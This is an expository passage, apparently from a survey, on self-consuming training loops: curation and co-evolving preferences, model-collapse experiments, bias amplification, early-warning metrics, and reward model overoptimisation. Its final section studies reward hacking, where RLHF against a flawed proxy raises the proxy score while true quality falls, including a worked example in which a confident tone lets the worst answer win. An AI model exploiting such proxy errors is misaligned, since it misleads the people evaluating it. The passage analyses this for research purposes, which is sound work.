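User selection narrows a model toward what users prefer, whereas chance narrows it in no particular direction. For instance, the public dataset JourneyDB collects pictures that users of the image service Midjourney chose to enlarge, so any generator trained on it learns from the pictures those users preferred.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, the model produces K candidates, and a user picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is a fixed reward. With two candidates, this is the formula that reward models use. The next model fits the picked candidates perfectly, so the sampling error in the Gaussian example does not arise.

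A case with only two items, A and B, shows the process. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and the next model trains on the winner of each random pair. If A's current share is p, both candidates are A with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). A's next share is therefore

p² + 0.6 · 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2·p(1 − p).

| Round | Share of A | Win rate against the original model | Entropy |
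|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 50.5% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 51.0% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 51.5% | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 53.9% | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 54.9% | 0.07 |

Each version beats its predecessor and the original, and the preference score never falls. The total gain can never exceed five percentage points, because a model that produces only A wins just 55% of comparisons with a model that produces both outputs equally often. A model that reaches this limit has lost one of its two possible outputs.

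Whether that is a good trade depends on why users choose A 60% of the time. If every user slightly prefers A and chooses with some randomness, the change does little harm. But the rate would also be 60% if three in five users always wanted A and the rest always wanted B. In that case, the original model gave everyone the item they wanted half the time, while the final model always gives it to the majority and never to the minority. Average satisfaction still rises from 50% to 60%. The record of choices looks the same in both cases unless someone tracks individual users.

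The general result covers any number of items. If r* is the highest reward that the original model can reach, then each round satisfies

new average of e^r ≥ old average of e^r + ((K − 1)/K) · (variance of e^r)/e^(r*).

The guaranteed improvement in each round is proportional to the variance in reward among the outputs. In the two-item case, with e^r equal to 1.5 for A and 1 for B, the guaranteed gain in the first round is 0.021 and the actual gain is 0.025. The variance goes to zero as the average approaches its maximum. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the original model gives some probability to the top-reward outputs, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs. In this idealised setting, the model keeps its variety among the items tied for most popular and loses everything even slightly less popular.

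When users choose from a very large number of candidates, *t* rounds of selection and refitting give the same model as a single RLHF run from the starting model with a KL penalty of weight 1/*t*. This penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, and it weakens with each round. A developer who just trains on popular outputs is therefore doing preference optimisation, even without ever running a reward-maximising algorithm.

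Mixing in reference data stops the complete loss of variety. Let λ again be the share of each round's data that comes from the model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a loop that starts from the reference distribution always has an average e^r above the reference level, and that if λ is below 1/K, the KL divergence from the current model to the reference never exceeds

ln((1 − λ)/(1 − Kλ)).

With four candidates, this guarantee applies only when less than a quarter of the data is synthetic. At λ = 0.1, the limit is 0.41. We can compute the outcome exactly in the two-item case. If the reference data is split evenly between A and B, A's share settles at 55% when half of each round's data is reference data, 79% when a tenth is, and 98% when a hundredth is.

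Their runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, follow the same pattern. The "user" was a classifier, a program that estimates which class a picture belongs to. When the reward was the estimated probability of an airplane, the generator produced almost only airplanes within ten rounds, while the average reward rose steadily. Another run rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The class proportions still moved further and further apart, because its confidence was higher for some classes than others. When two-thirds of each round was real photographs, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose before levelling off. The drift under the confidence reward is more worrying in practice, because someone who chose confidence as a neutral measure of quality would have had no reason to check the class balance.

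### Tastes that move towards the output

With fixed tastes, the preference score at least measures something that stays put. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* removes that assumption. Each item x has a list of features φ(x), scaled to length 1, and a similar list w, of length at most 1, describes users' tastes. The reward of an item is the dot product of the two lists, which lies between −1 and 1, and users pick a candidate with a probability proportional to e^(τ × reward), where a larger τ means more decisive choices. Two equations then drive the loop:

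p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − λ)·p_ref(x) + λ·p_t(x)·H_t(x)

w_{t+1} = (1 − α)·w_t + α·(average features of the outputs of p_{t+1})

In the first equation, p_ref is the reference data and H_t(x) is K times the chance that x wins against K − 1 random rivals, so H_t(x) is above 1 for popular items. In the second equation, tastes move a fraction α of the way towards the new model's output.

Return to two items, now with features (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. Let users start with tastes of (0.6, 0.4) and let τ be 2, so that A again beats B 60% of the time. Tastes move 30% of the way each round, and there is no reference data. If the first model produces both items equally often, A takes over. But suppose that only 10% of its outputs are A:

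| Round | Share of A | Chance that users pick A over B | Average reward by current tastes | Average reward by starting tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 60% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 11.8% | 46% | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 36% | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 20% | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 13% | 0.97 | 0.40 |

In the first round, selection favours A because users prefer it. But users have mostly seen B, and they come to prefer B before A can become common. Satisfaction more than doubles even as the model drops A, and users end up slightly worse off by their original tastes. If tastes moved only 1% of the way each round, A would win from the same starting point, so the outcome depends on how quickly the model changes relative to users' tastes.

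The paper proves that, for any number of items, every single item is a possible end state when there is no reference data. In that state, the model produces only that item, and users' tastes match the item's features exactly. The reward is the dot product of φ(x) with itself, which is 1, the highest possible value. User satisfaction is therefore perfect in every one of these end states, so a survey taken then could not show whether the model had adapted to users' tastes or had shifted those tastes toward its own output.

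The paper also proves that an item with a large enough lead locks in, provided no other item has the same features. The abstract calls this lead an "initial advantage", but the theorem requires a very large lead. If the items have no features in common, the leading item must already make up more than seven-eighths of the output, and tastes must already be close to that item. The two-item example suggests that much smaller leads can be enough, though the theorem does not cover them.

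### A single end state when reference data are added

With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same end state from any starting point. In the two-item example, with reference data split evenly, this happens when the model supplies no more than two-thirds of each round's data. At 90% synthetic data, there are still two stable end states, one with 93% A and one with 93% B. At 50%, there is only one, in which the model produces both items equally and users are indifferent between them.

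Mixing in reference data protects variety, but it doesn't preserve the tastes people began with. If every starting point leads to the same end state, users who loved A and users who loved B end up with the same tastes, and no one can tell from the end state which they originally preferred. The reference data and the mixing share determine the outcome, so whoever picks the reference data also picks the tastes people end up with. In the lock-in case, starting tastes still have some influence on which item wins.

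*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* uses this dependence to design reference data. The designer names the features that must remain common, then searches for the cheapest reference data that will keep them so. In a test on CIFAR-10, the target was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of the output each, and pictures of these classes were expensive to collect. Evenly split reference data missed the target at a cost of 41,000 units per round, with shares between 5.9% and 7.7%, but met it at 65,600. The designed mixture met it at 44,043, with two-thirds of each round's data synthetic.

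The proof of a single end state requires λ(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) bound how strongly a round of selection can respond to changes in the model and in tastes, respectively. These bounds are extremely conservative. In the two-item example with τ = 2, the condition requires fewer than one item in 30,000 to be synthetic, although two in three would still give a single end state. Even if users barely discriminate between items, the condition requires a synthetic share below one sixth.

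The experiments fall far outside the range the proof covers. They used τ = 5, for which the condition allows about one synthetic item in ten billion, but the smallest synthetic share in the main comparison was one in ten. At that share, a generator's output stayed close to evenly split across the ten classes over 20 rounds, whether its simulated users began by favouring airplanes or cats. With no real photographs, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in the first case, and cats came to dominate in the second. When GPT-2, a small language model, was retrained on its own news articles, the share of sports stories passed 90% within ten rounds, although its proportions fluctuated and were uneven even after training on purely real data.

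These runs are better evidence about selection than about changing tastes. The simulated users moved only 1% of the way towards the output each round, so they kept 82% of their starting tastes after 20 rounds. They also strongly liked the winning class, airplanes, from the start. When the experimenters raised the rate to 30%, the users' preference for airplanes weakened at first and then returned as airplanes spread, which delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. None of the runs reproduces the case in the table above, where people end up liking what they once liked less.

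### Several models that share data

The web mixes the outputs of many models and the choices of many groups of users. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs. Each model has its own users, with their own reward. If both models use enough real data, the pair settles on a stable point, much as a single model does. They then ask whether curating a larger share of a model's data makes its users happier.

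For a single model whose users do the selecting, the answer is yes. For two models it depends on how they respond to each other. Extra curated data push the first model in some direction. The second model trains on the changed outputs and changes too, and its new outputs feed back into the first. Once everything has settled, the effect on the first model's alignment, meaning its average reward on a test set, is proportional to

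(direction that raises the reward) · S · (direction in which curated data push the model),

where S is a matrix that collects all the feedback between the two. If S left directions alone, any push that pointed roughly the right way would help. Because S can rotate and stretch them, a helpful push can end up doing harm.

The clearest test used two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, one with simulated users who liked warm colours and the other with users who liked cool ones. Half of each model's data was real and half curated. The experimenters then added 2,000 curated images per round to the warm model's 8,000 training images. This raised the warm model's reward when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it when the share was higher. All the users chose honestly, but many of the added images were ones that the cool model's users had liked, and a label such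 as "people chose this" does not show which people chose them.

A simulation with Gaussian models isolates the feedback between the two models. When the link between them was strong, more curation for the first lowered the reward of the second, even though the immediate effect was helpful. The paper also works through a small text-and-image example in which curation harms the model that receives it, but retraining would not converge in that example. Two rounds multiply one kind of deviation by about −1.64, so the deviation would keep growing, and the calculated effect describes a point the models would never reach. The image experiment is more reliable evidence because both models did stop changing.

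Zhang and colleagues took two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, one for summarising long articles and one for paraphrasing short texts, and trained each only on data from the other's domain. Each model's reward on its own task hardly changed, but its reward on the other's inputs rose, which shows that both models had changed considerably. Here the change was an improvement, but scores on the original tasks would have looked just as flat if the models had got worse on the other's inputs.

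### Finite items and assumed tastes

The results on curated data treat a model as a list of probabilities, one for each possible item or region of outputs, and assume that training can set them to any values. This leaves out sampling error, the entire cause of narrowing in the Gaussian example, and no theorem here covers sampling error and curation together. It also leaves out the errors of real training, so the theory predicts the lock-in but not the blurring that appeared when the co-evolution experiments used a different type of image generator. In that case, airplanes reached only about 60% after ten rounds, and the blur made the classifier less certain of what the pictures showed.

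The theory's implications also depend on what counts as an item. In the experiments, an item is a whole class, so a generator that makes only airplanes can still make many different airplanes. If two items have identical features, users cannot tell them apart by reward, and the co-evolution paper proves that neither can then hold a stable monopoly. Probability can move between them without affecting satisfaction. Real outputs include many near-duplicates, so the theory predicts which kind of output will win but not how much variety will remain within that kind. In the theory, selection alone cannot introduce an item that the model never produces, but a real network sometimes generates something new. The paper extends its analysis from finite lists to continuous spaces, which removes the fixed list of items but still assumes perfect refitting.

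The equation for tastes is a bigger assumption, because it supposes that people move steadily towards the average of what they see, never get bored, and keep no lasting attachment to what they liked before. Boredom could work against lock-in, since people would start to choose whatever had become rare. If some part of each person's taste never changed, the end state would partly reflect it, and low satisfaction could then serve as a warning. The paper discusses random exposure, separate groups of users, and tastes that respond less to large gaps, but it does not prove lock-in or a single end state for any of these. Studies of AI-assisted writing suggest that exposure shifts what people write and think, but they do not establish how fast tastes move or whether they follow this equation.

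## Experiments with models retrained on their own text and images

Real networks make errors that the theory leaves out, so researchers need experiments to find out how fast a model gets worse and which scores show it. Most experiments run the same loop of sampling and refitting for several generations, on partly or wholly synthetic data. They usually score each generation on original data kept out of the loop.

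### The first experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* after a first version circulated in 2023. They conclude that indiscriminate training on generated content causes irreversible defects, in which the "tails" of the original data (its rarest cases) disappear. In their language experiment, they fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned each later model on text generated by its predecessor.

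The result was milder than the title suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that perplexity on real test text rose at first, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Meanwhile, later models mostly wrote text to which the original model assigned a higher probability, but occasionally wrote text it would never have produced. So anyone who graded typical samples with the original model would have seen an improvement. The original model is a fixed reference, but it can score only the text later models write, so its scores don't show what those models have stopped writing.

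With images, researchers can measure quality and variety separately. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues trained one kind of generator on photographs of faces and another on handwritten digits (*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, 2024). They used three scores that compare generated images with real ones from outside the loop. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, measures quality. Recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates, measures variety. The Fréchet inception distance measures how much the generated images as a whole differ from the real ones.

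Most image generators have a setting that trades variety for quality by biasing samples toward the model's most typical outputs. Without this bias, precision, recall and distance from real images all got worse within five generations of training on generated images alone. With it, precision rose, but recall fell even faster and the distance from real images still grew. By the tenth generation, the unbiased loop produced illegible digits. The biased loop produced realistic digits that hardly varied, a fault that a person checking single pictures would have missed.

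Keeping the original photographs in every training set slowed the decline, and adding enough fresh real images in each generation stopped it. The error then settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and generated images, not on the quality of the first model. In simulations with Gaussian models, a modest amount of generated data helped, as more real data would have. But when sampling was biased, too much generated data did harm, and the tolerable ratio of generated to real data fell as the amount of real data increased.

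In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) used logic expressions, which a program can check for correctness. They trained a small language model, with 10.6 million parameters, on 10,000 expressions that evaluate to True, such as "not ( True and False )". They trained a new model from scratch in each of 50 generations, and each model wrote 10,000 new expressions. About a fifth of the first model's expressions were wrong, but by generation 6 every expression was correct. By generation 39 the model wrote the same expression every time.

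The model's answers were checked against a standard outside the loop, and they still earned a perfect score as their variety disappeared. Even the number of distinct expressions held steady until about generation 10, although the average difference between expressions was already falling steeply. It then dropped to around 400 by generation 15. Briesch and colleagues also used a validation loss to choose the best version of each model, but the validation data came from the loop.

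The model became more accurate because the loop amplified whichever kind of expression was already in the majority, not because the model learned logic. When the researchers started from expressions that all evaluate to False, the share of False expressions dipped and then climbed to 100% in the same way. From an even mixture, two of five runs moved towards True, one moved to False, and two stayed even.

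One likely cause is the sampling temperature, which Briesch and colleagues set to 0.8. A temperature below 1 makes a model choose its more likely options even more often. If a model assigns two options probabilities of 80% and 20%, sampling at 0.8 produces them 85% and 15% of the time. If each later model learns the proportions in its training data perfectly, the split reaches nearly 99% to 1% after five rounds.

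Fresh data again reduced the loss of variety. In a version where the dataset grew each generation, variety fell by 11% over the 50 generations when a quarter of the added expressions were fresh, and by about 36% when 1% or none were. Each main result comes from a single run, although shorter repeats showed the same decline.

### Keeping the old data

The steepest declines occurred in loops that discarded the original data after the first generation. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that generated text on the web accumulates alongside older text instead of replacing it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. For each generation, they trained a new network from scratch, either on only its predecessor's stories or on the original stories plus everything generated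 since.

Loss on the original test stories rose over the generations when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when data accumulated. The published samples run to the tenth generation for replacement and the fifth for accumulation. The retrained models did not write the test stories, but neither did humans, since TinyStories was generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, so the researchers tried an entirely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate. Loss still rose, but more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories matters in itself.

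A linear regression explains the difference. The model has *d* parameters, and each round supplies *T* examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². The first model learns from noisy versions of the true labels. Every later round adds labels that the latest model assigns, again with fresh noise. After *n* rounds, the expected squared error against the true rule is

- with replacement: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · n
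- with accumulation: σ²d/(T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. By round *i*, the newest data make up only 1/*i* of the training set, so their noise moves the model only 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. With σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111, the errors are as follows:

| Rounds | Replacement | Growing dataset, all synthetic | Accumulation |
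|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

The loop's own scores do not reflect the growing error in the replacement column. Each model fits its predecessor's labels as well as the first model fitted the true ones, so the average training error is 0.91 in every round. A validation set labelled the same way would give an error of 1.1 in every round. On examples with true labels and the same noise, the error would rise from 1.1 to 11 over the 100 rounds.

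Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar contrast over eight rounds with a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules. Human faces were a partial exception, because test error still rose under accumulation, although much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces also lost details such as glasses. The regression does not cover this loss of detail, because it measures average error and has no rare features that could disappear.

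### What counts as collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict this one. They ask whether error keeps falling as a dataset grows if a fixed share *p* of it is synthetic. In their regression, the synthetic labels follow a wrong rule, whose predictions differ from the truth by an average squared amount *c*². When the number of examples *n* is much larger than *d*, the error on real data is approximately

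σ²d/n + p²c².

Adding data shrinks the first term but not the second. A model fitted to the mixture learns a blend of the true rule and the wrong one, which differs from the true rule by *p* times the gap between the two. Collapse here means that the error stops falling as more data is added.

Summaries quote different shares of synthetic data as enough to cause collapse. The first version of the paper gives 1%, while *Context Collapse* (2026) gives 0.1%. The formula has no threshold. With σ² and c² both equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1% puts a floor of 0.0001 under the error, and a share of 0.1% puts the floor at 0.000001. If the model has 100 parameters, the ordinary sampling error falls to the level of the floor at one million examples in the first case and 100 million in the second. A small synthetic share therefore eventually stops progress, but only after the error is already very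 low.

The theorem also covers any data that deviate from the truth, including careless human labels, and assumes that the deviation stays the same however large the dataset becomes. In the regression by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, however, the labels come from models that improve as *T* grows. Both results can therefore be true, because accumulation can keep error from growing over the rounds even if synthetic data of fixed quality keeps it from shrinking as the dataset grows.

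Dohmatob and colleagues tested their prediction by training small image networks on handwritten digits. When part of the training data had synthetic labels, error on correctly labelled test digits levelled off as the dataset grew. They also trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on a mix of children's stories and the model's own versions of them. The synthetic stories slowed improvement on original test stories. The researchers expected a plateau to follow, but the experiment showed only the slowdown. A developer would see the test loss still falling and would need a second run, on real data alone, to know that it could have fallen faster.

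Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the dispute to differing definitions of model collapse. They reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight. Three describe changes in average loss on real data: it rises catastrophically, rises at all, or grows without limit. Four describe changes in what the model generates: variance shrinks towards zero, whole categories vanish or blur together, rare cases disappear, or the model produces things that real data would never contain. The eighth is a change in how quickly the model improves with more data, which is the subject of *Strong Model Collapse*.

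Whether an experiment shows collapse can depend on how collapse is defined. In the face generator that kept its original photographs, the distance from real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues treated the increase as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the levelling off in the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse. The OPT-125M run counts as collapse if any rise in loss or the appearance of invented text is enough, but not if the loss must grow forever. In late 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted that the field still had no general definition.

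Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions, because large developers keep their real data, collect more every year, and filter it better. Under those conditions, they predict, average loss will neither rise sharply nor grow without limit, but models will lose some rare cases, and nobody knows how many or how fast. They also calculate how long full collapse, where only one output remains, would take in a simple model that redraws its whole dataset each round. The expected number of rounds is proportional to the size of the dataset times its entropy. For a quadrillion tokens of public text, that comes to trillions of rounds, though a rare word can vanish far sooner.

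This is a strong answer to the claim that generated text will make future models useless. It is weaker evidence that variety will survive because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, no theory yet connects accumulating data to anything except average loss. Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo co-wrote both this paper and the accumulation study, and the conditions this paper treats as realistic are close to those under which the earlier study's theorem holds. Those conditions describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. In later stages, developers may train on a much smaller set of fresh outputs from the current model, which is closer to replacing data than accumulating it.

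### Bias that grows without collapse

A model can keep its average accuracy and still become less fair or balanced. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* reports an experiment in which GPT-2 trained repeatedly on its own output, using a benchmark the researchers built from US political news. The model became more politically skewed with each cycle, mostly towards the right. None of the three countermeasures, which included accumulating data, stopped the skew from growing, even when they kept collapse under control. A flat loss curve would therefore not have revealed the growing skew.

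In that experiment, the model affects only its own training text. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also includes the model's effect on users. If a model serves one group badly, that group sends fewer queries, and the next model is trained on less data from that group. This combines retraining on synthetic text with the performative loop in the lender and hospital examples.

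In a hypothetical example, the loop can raise average accuracy while the model gets worse. Suppose two groups each send half the queries, and the model answers 90% of the first group's queries correctly and 60% of the second's, for an average of 75%. The second group then sends half as many queries, and accuracy on them falls to 55%. Average accuracy on incoming queries rises to 78%, although the model has improved for neither group. On a test set with the original proportions, accuracy would fall to 72.5%.

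### Entropy and drift as early warnings

If loss reacts late, some other measurement might react sooner. Xie and Hu recommend watching for falling entropy and fewer distinct phrases. Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, goes further and claims that internal signals reliably give warning before validation scores get worse. One signal is *anchor entropy*, the average entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of prompts. The other is *representation drift*, which compares the average internal activations z that the same prompts produce in consecutive generations:

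drift at generation g = ‖z_g − z_{g−1}‖² / ‖z_{g−1}‖²,

averaged over a few generations. Both signals are supposed to shrink before collapse. Shrinking drift is ambiguous, however, because a healthy model that has nearly finished learning also changes less and less.

The clearest test uses GPT-2 and WikiText-2 over ten generations of retraining. One run has no safeguards, one always includes 10% real text, and one uses a regulator that reduces the share of synthetic text when entropy falls. Each cell below gives entropy, then validation perplexity.

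| Generation | No safeguards | 10% real text | With the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 | 3.48, 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07, 25.7 | 2.15, 27.8 | 3.07, 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64, 23.0 | 1.69, 32.9 | 2.80, 23.4 |
| 3 | 2.12, 25.2 | 1.71, 34.0 | 2.63, 21.9 |
| 4 | 1.25, 50.1 | 1.79, 33.8 | 2.51, 21.5 |
| 7 | 0.87, 130.0 | 1.98, 31.9 | 2.55, 20.2 |
| 10 | 0.78, 208.0 | 2.21, 29.7 | 2.46, 21.0 |

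In the first column, perplexity is misleading at first. It improves from 30.9 to 23.0 over two generations while entropy falls from 3.48 to 2.64, and perplexity later reaches 208. The proposed alarm does not go off during those two generations, because it triggers only when entropy drops below half its starting value, here 1.74, which happens at generation 4. Perplexity starts to rise at generation 3, and by generation 4 it has more than doubled from its low.

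The claimed lead time depends on a lax definition of visible collapse. Zhang counts collapse as visible only when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value and never recovers. In this run, that threshold is 115, which perplexity passes at generation 7, so the entropy alarm appears to come three generations early. A developer watching for a clear rise in perplexity would have noticed the problem by the time the entropy alarm went off.

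The alarm also triggers at generation 2 in the run with 10% real text. That run never collapses, and its final perplexity of 29.7 is slightly better than at the start. Zhang formally defines the hidden phase as the period when entropy is below half its initial value but perplexity is still close to where it started. In these figures, only the run that recovers meets that definition.

A different threshold would not help. To warn before perplexity starts rising, the alarm would have to trigger by generation 2, when entropy is still at 76% of its starting value. With a threshold that high, it would also trigger in both of the other runs. Avoiding a false alarm in the run with 10% real text would require a threshold below 49%, and the alarm would then come at generation 4. Entropy eventually separates the collapsing run from the others, but by then perplexity does too.

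The paper's main evidence comes from five runs on TinyStories. The synthetic share rises from 25% in generation 1 to 100% in generation 4 and stays there; the reported average share of 89.3% matches 14 generations on this schedule. The median alarm comes at generation 4, with quartiles of 4 and 6, and the median visible collapse comes at generation 6, with both quartiles at 6. Zhang reports that the alarm came first in all five runs. That is inconsistent with the quartiles, which for five runs imply that the alarm came no earlier than the collapse in at least one run.

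The same dataset provides controls for the regulator:

| Method | Average synthetic share | Final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 89% | about 190 million |
| Regulator | 27% | 11.9 |
| Regulator's settings in shuffled order | 29% | 11.6 |
| Constant share | 50% | 13.7 |
| Constant share | 27% | 10.9 |

Shuffling the regulator's settings breaks the link between entropy and the response, but the result is about as good. A constant synthetic share of 27% does slightly better than the regulator. Zhang replies that nobody could have known in advance that 27% was a good choice, and that a regulator might adapt better when conditions change. That may be true, but a constant 50% also prevented collapse, and no experiment in the paper varies the conditions. The simplest explanation is that real text prevented the collapse. Nearly three-quarters of the training data is real when the synthetic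 share averages 27%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the method needs no continued access to real data beyond a small fixed set.

Zhang also claims that models become harder to rescue before the damage is visible. In one TinyStories run, a short repair with 0.5% real text brought perplexity to 64 for the generation 2 model, 57 for generation 4, 92 for generation 6 and 124 for generation 8. So the model was easier to repair at generation 4 than at generation 2, and repair became harder only around the time collapse was typically visible. A longer repair with 10% real text brought all four models to between 37 and 41. Recovery here took a modest amount of real data, although Xie and Hu describe recovery from collapse as nearly impossible.

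The paper also reports on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 for 25 generations. The entropy of its predictions fell before its accuracy did. But the experiment sharpened each model's predictions before using them as labels for the next model. This trains the next model to be more confident, so the setup itself caused some of the fall in entropy.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, measure contraction from the models' answers. They give every generation the same prompts, use a separate, frozen program to turn each answer into 384 numbers, and calculate how widely the answers spread in that 384-dimensional space. Their score is roughly the sum of the logarithms of the spread in each dimension. Over 50 generations on technical documents, the score fell by 151 when each generation restarted from the same base model and by 1,537 when each continued from its predecessor's parameters.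 Averaged over the dimensions, the spread shrank by about a third in the first case and by 98% in the second.

Because this difference is large, it matters which design resembles practice. Gu and colleagues say that carrying the parameters forward matches real pipelines, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no leading model that was pretrained that way. The design seems more relevant to repeated fine-tuning. A second score in the same experiment, a cautious upper bound on the spread, stayed near zero while the first fell sharply, so a developer using only the second score would have seen no sign of a problem. The comparison also doesn't include loss on human text, so it can't show whether the warning came early.

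### When a fixed test set shows the damage

If a model trains mostly on its own output, its loss on the original data usually rises eventually. The loss may not rise if the training loop keeps enough real data, and scores based only on whether each output is acceptable may not get worse.

| Experiment | Score against an outside reference | How the score moved |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, OPT-125M | Perplexity on real text | Rose early, then settled above the start |
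| Alemohammad and colleagues, biased sampling | Distance from real images | Rose within five generations |
| Alemohammad and colleagues, biased sampling | Precision | Improved |
| Briesch and colleagues, synthetic data only | Correctness of expressions | Fell once, then reached 100% |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues, replacement | Loss on original stories | Rose over the generations |
| Zhang, GPT-2 without safeguards | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Improved for two generations, then rose ninefold |

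Ordinary validation can therefore generally detect this kind of damage if it uses a fixed set of human text, but not if it uses the loop's own data, as the constant errors in the regression show. Even on human text, the average loss can hide an increase that affects few examples. For example, if rare cases make up 1% of a test set and the model's loss on them rises by 2, their perplexity increases more than sevenfold. If the loss on everything else falls by 0.03, overall perplexity still improves by about 1%.

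Early rounds can also mislead because the model is still training on real text. In the TinyStories schedule, half the training data is still real at generation 2, and the GPT-2 figures look as though they come from the same schedule. Further training on real text would lower perplexity whatever effect the synthetic text had, and perplexity rises sharply just as the real text runs out. A developer who stopped that GPT-2 run at generation 2 would have chosen the model with the run's best validation score, even though its entropy had already fallen by 24%.

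## Experiments with reward models trained on human preferences

Developers can test a text generator on a fixed set of human writing, but they can't use such a set to determine which new reply people would like best. During RLHF they mostly watch the reward model's score, because fresh human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) says that when a model is trained to maximize a fixed reward model's score, that score almost always rises, while true quality improves at first and then often falls.

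### Why training finds the reward model's errors

If a reward model overrates a kind of answer that is common in its training comparisons, fitting it to those comparisons lowers the score. The remaining errors are therefore mostly on rare answers. Training a model to maximize the reward then makes the highest-scoring answers common, including overrated ones that used to be rare.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The starting model writes each of the first two 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. The answers' true quality scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a superficial feature, such as a confident tone. If only the third answer has this feature, with a score of 1, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

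This reward model would still do well in validation. If developers draw pairs of different answers from the starting model, 92% of the pairs contain the first and second answers, which the reward model ranks correctly. RLHF with a KL penalty ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/penalty weight) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller penalty weight therefore means harder optimisation:

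| KL penalty weight | Share of answers 1, 2 and 3 | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 78%, 13%, 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75%, 2%, 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14%, 0%, 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mainly replaces the second answer with the first. Stronger optimisation replaces the first answer with the third. The proxy reward rises in every row, but the last model is much worse than the starting model. The reward model hasn't changed, but it would misrank almost every pair of different answers from this last model.

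### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring this gap with human raters would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by letting a large reward model play the part of the people. Their experiment had four steps:

1. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters compared pairs of answers from a chat model and always preferred the one it scored higher.
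2. The researchers fitted much smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these comparisons.
3. They optimised the chat model's answers against a proxy.
4. The gold model scored the results, which it could do cheaply at every stage.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chat model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so the chat model's parameters never change. Its KL divergence from ordinary sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning, as in normal RLHF. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and setting the starting model's reward to zero, they found that these curves fitted the gold reward:

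- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. This β is not the KL penalty weight. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

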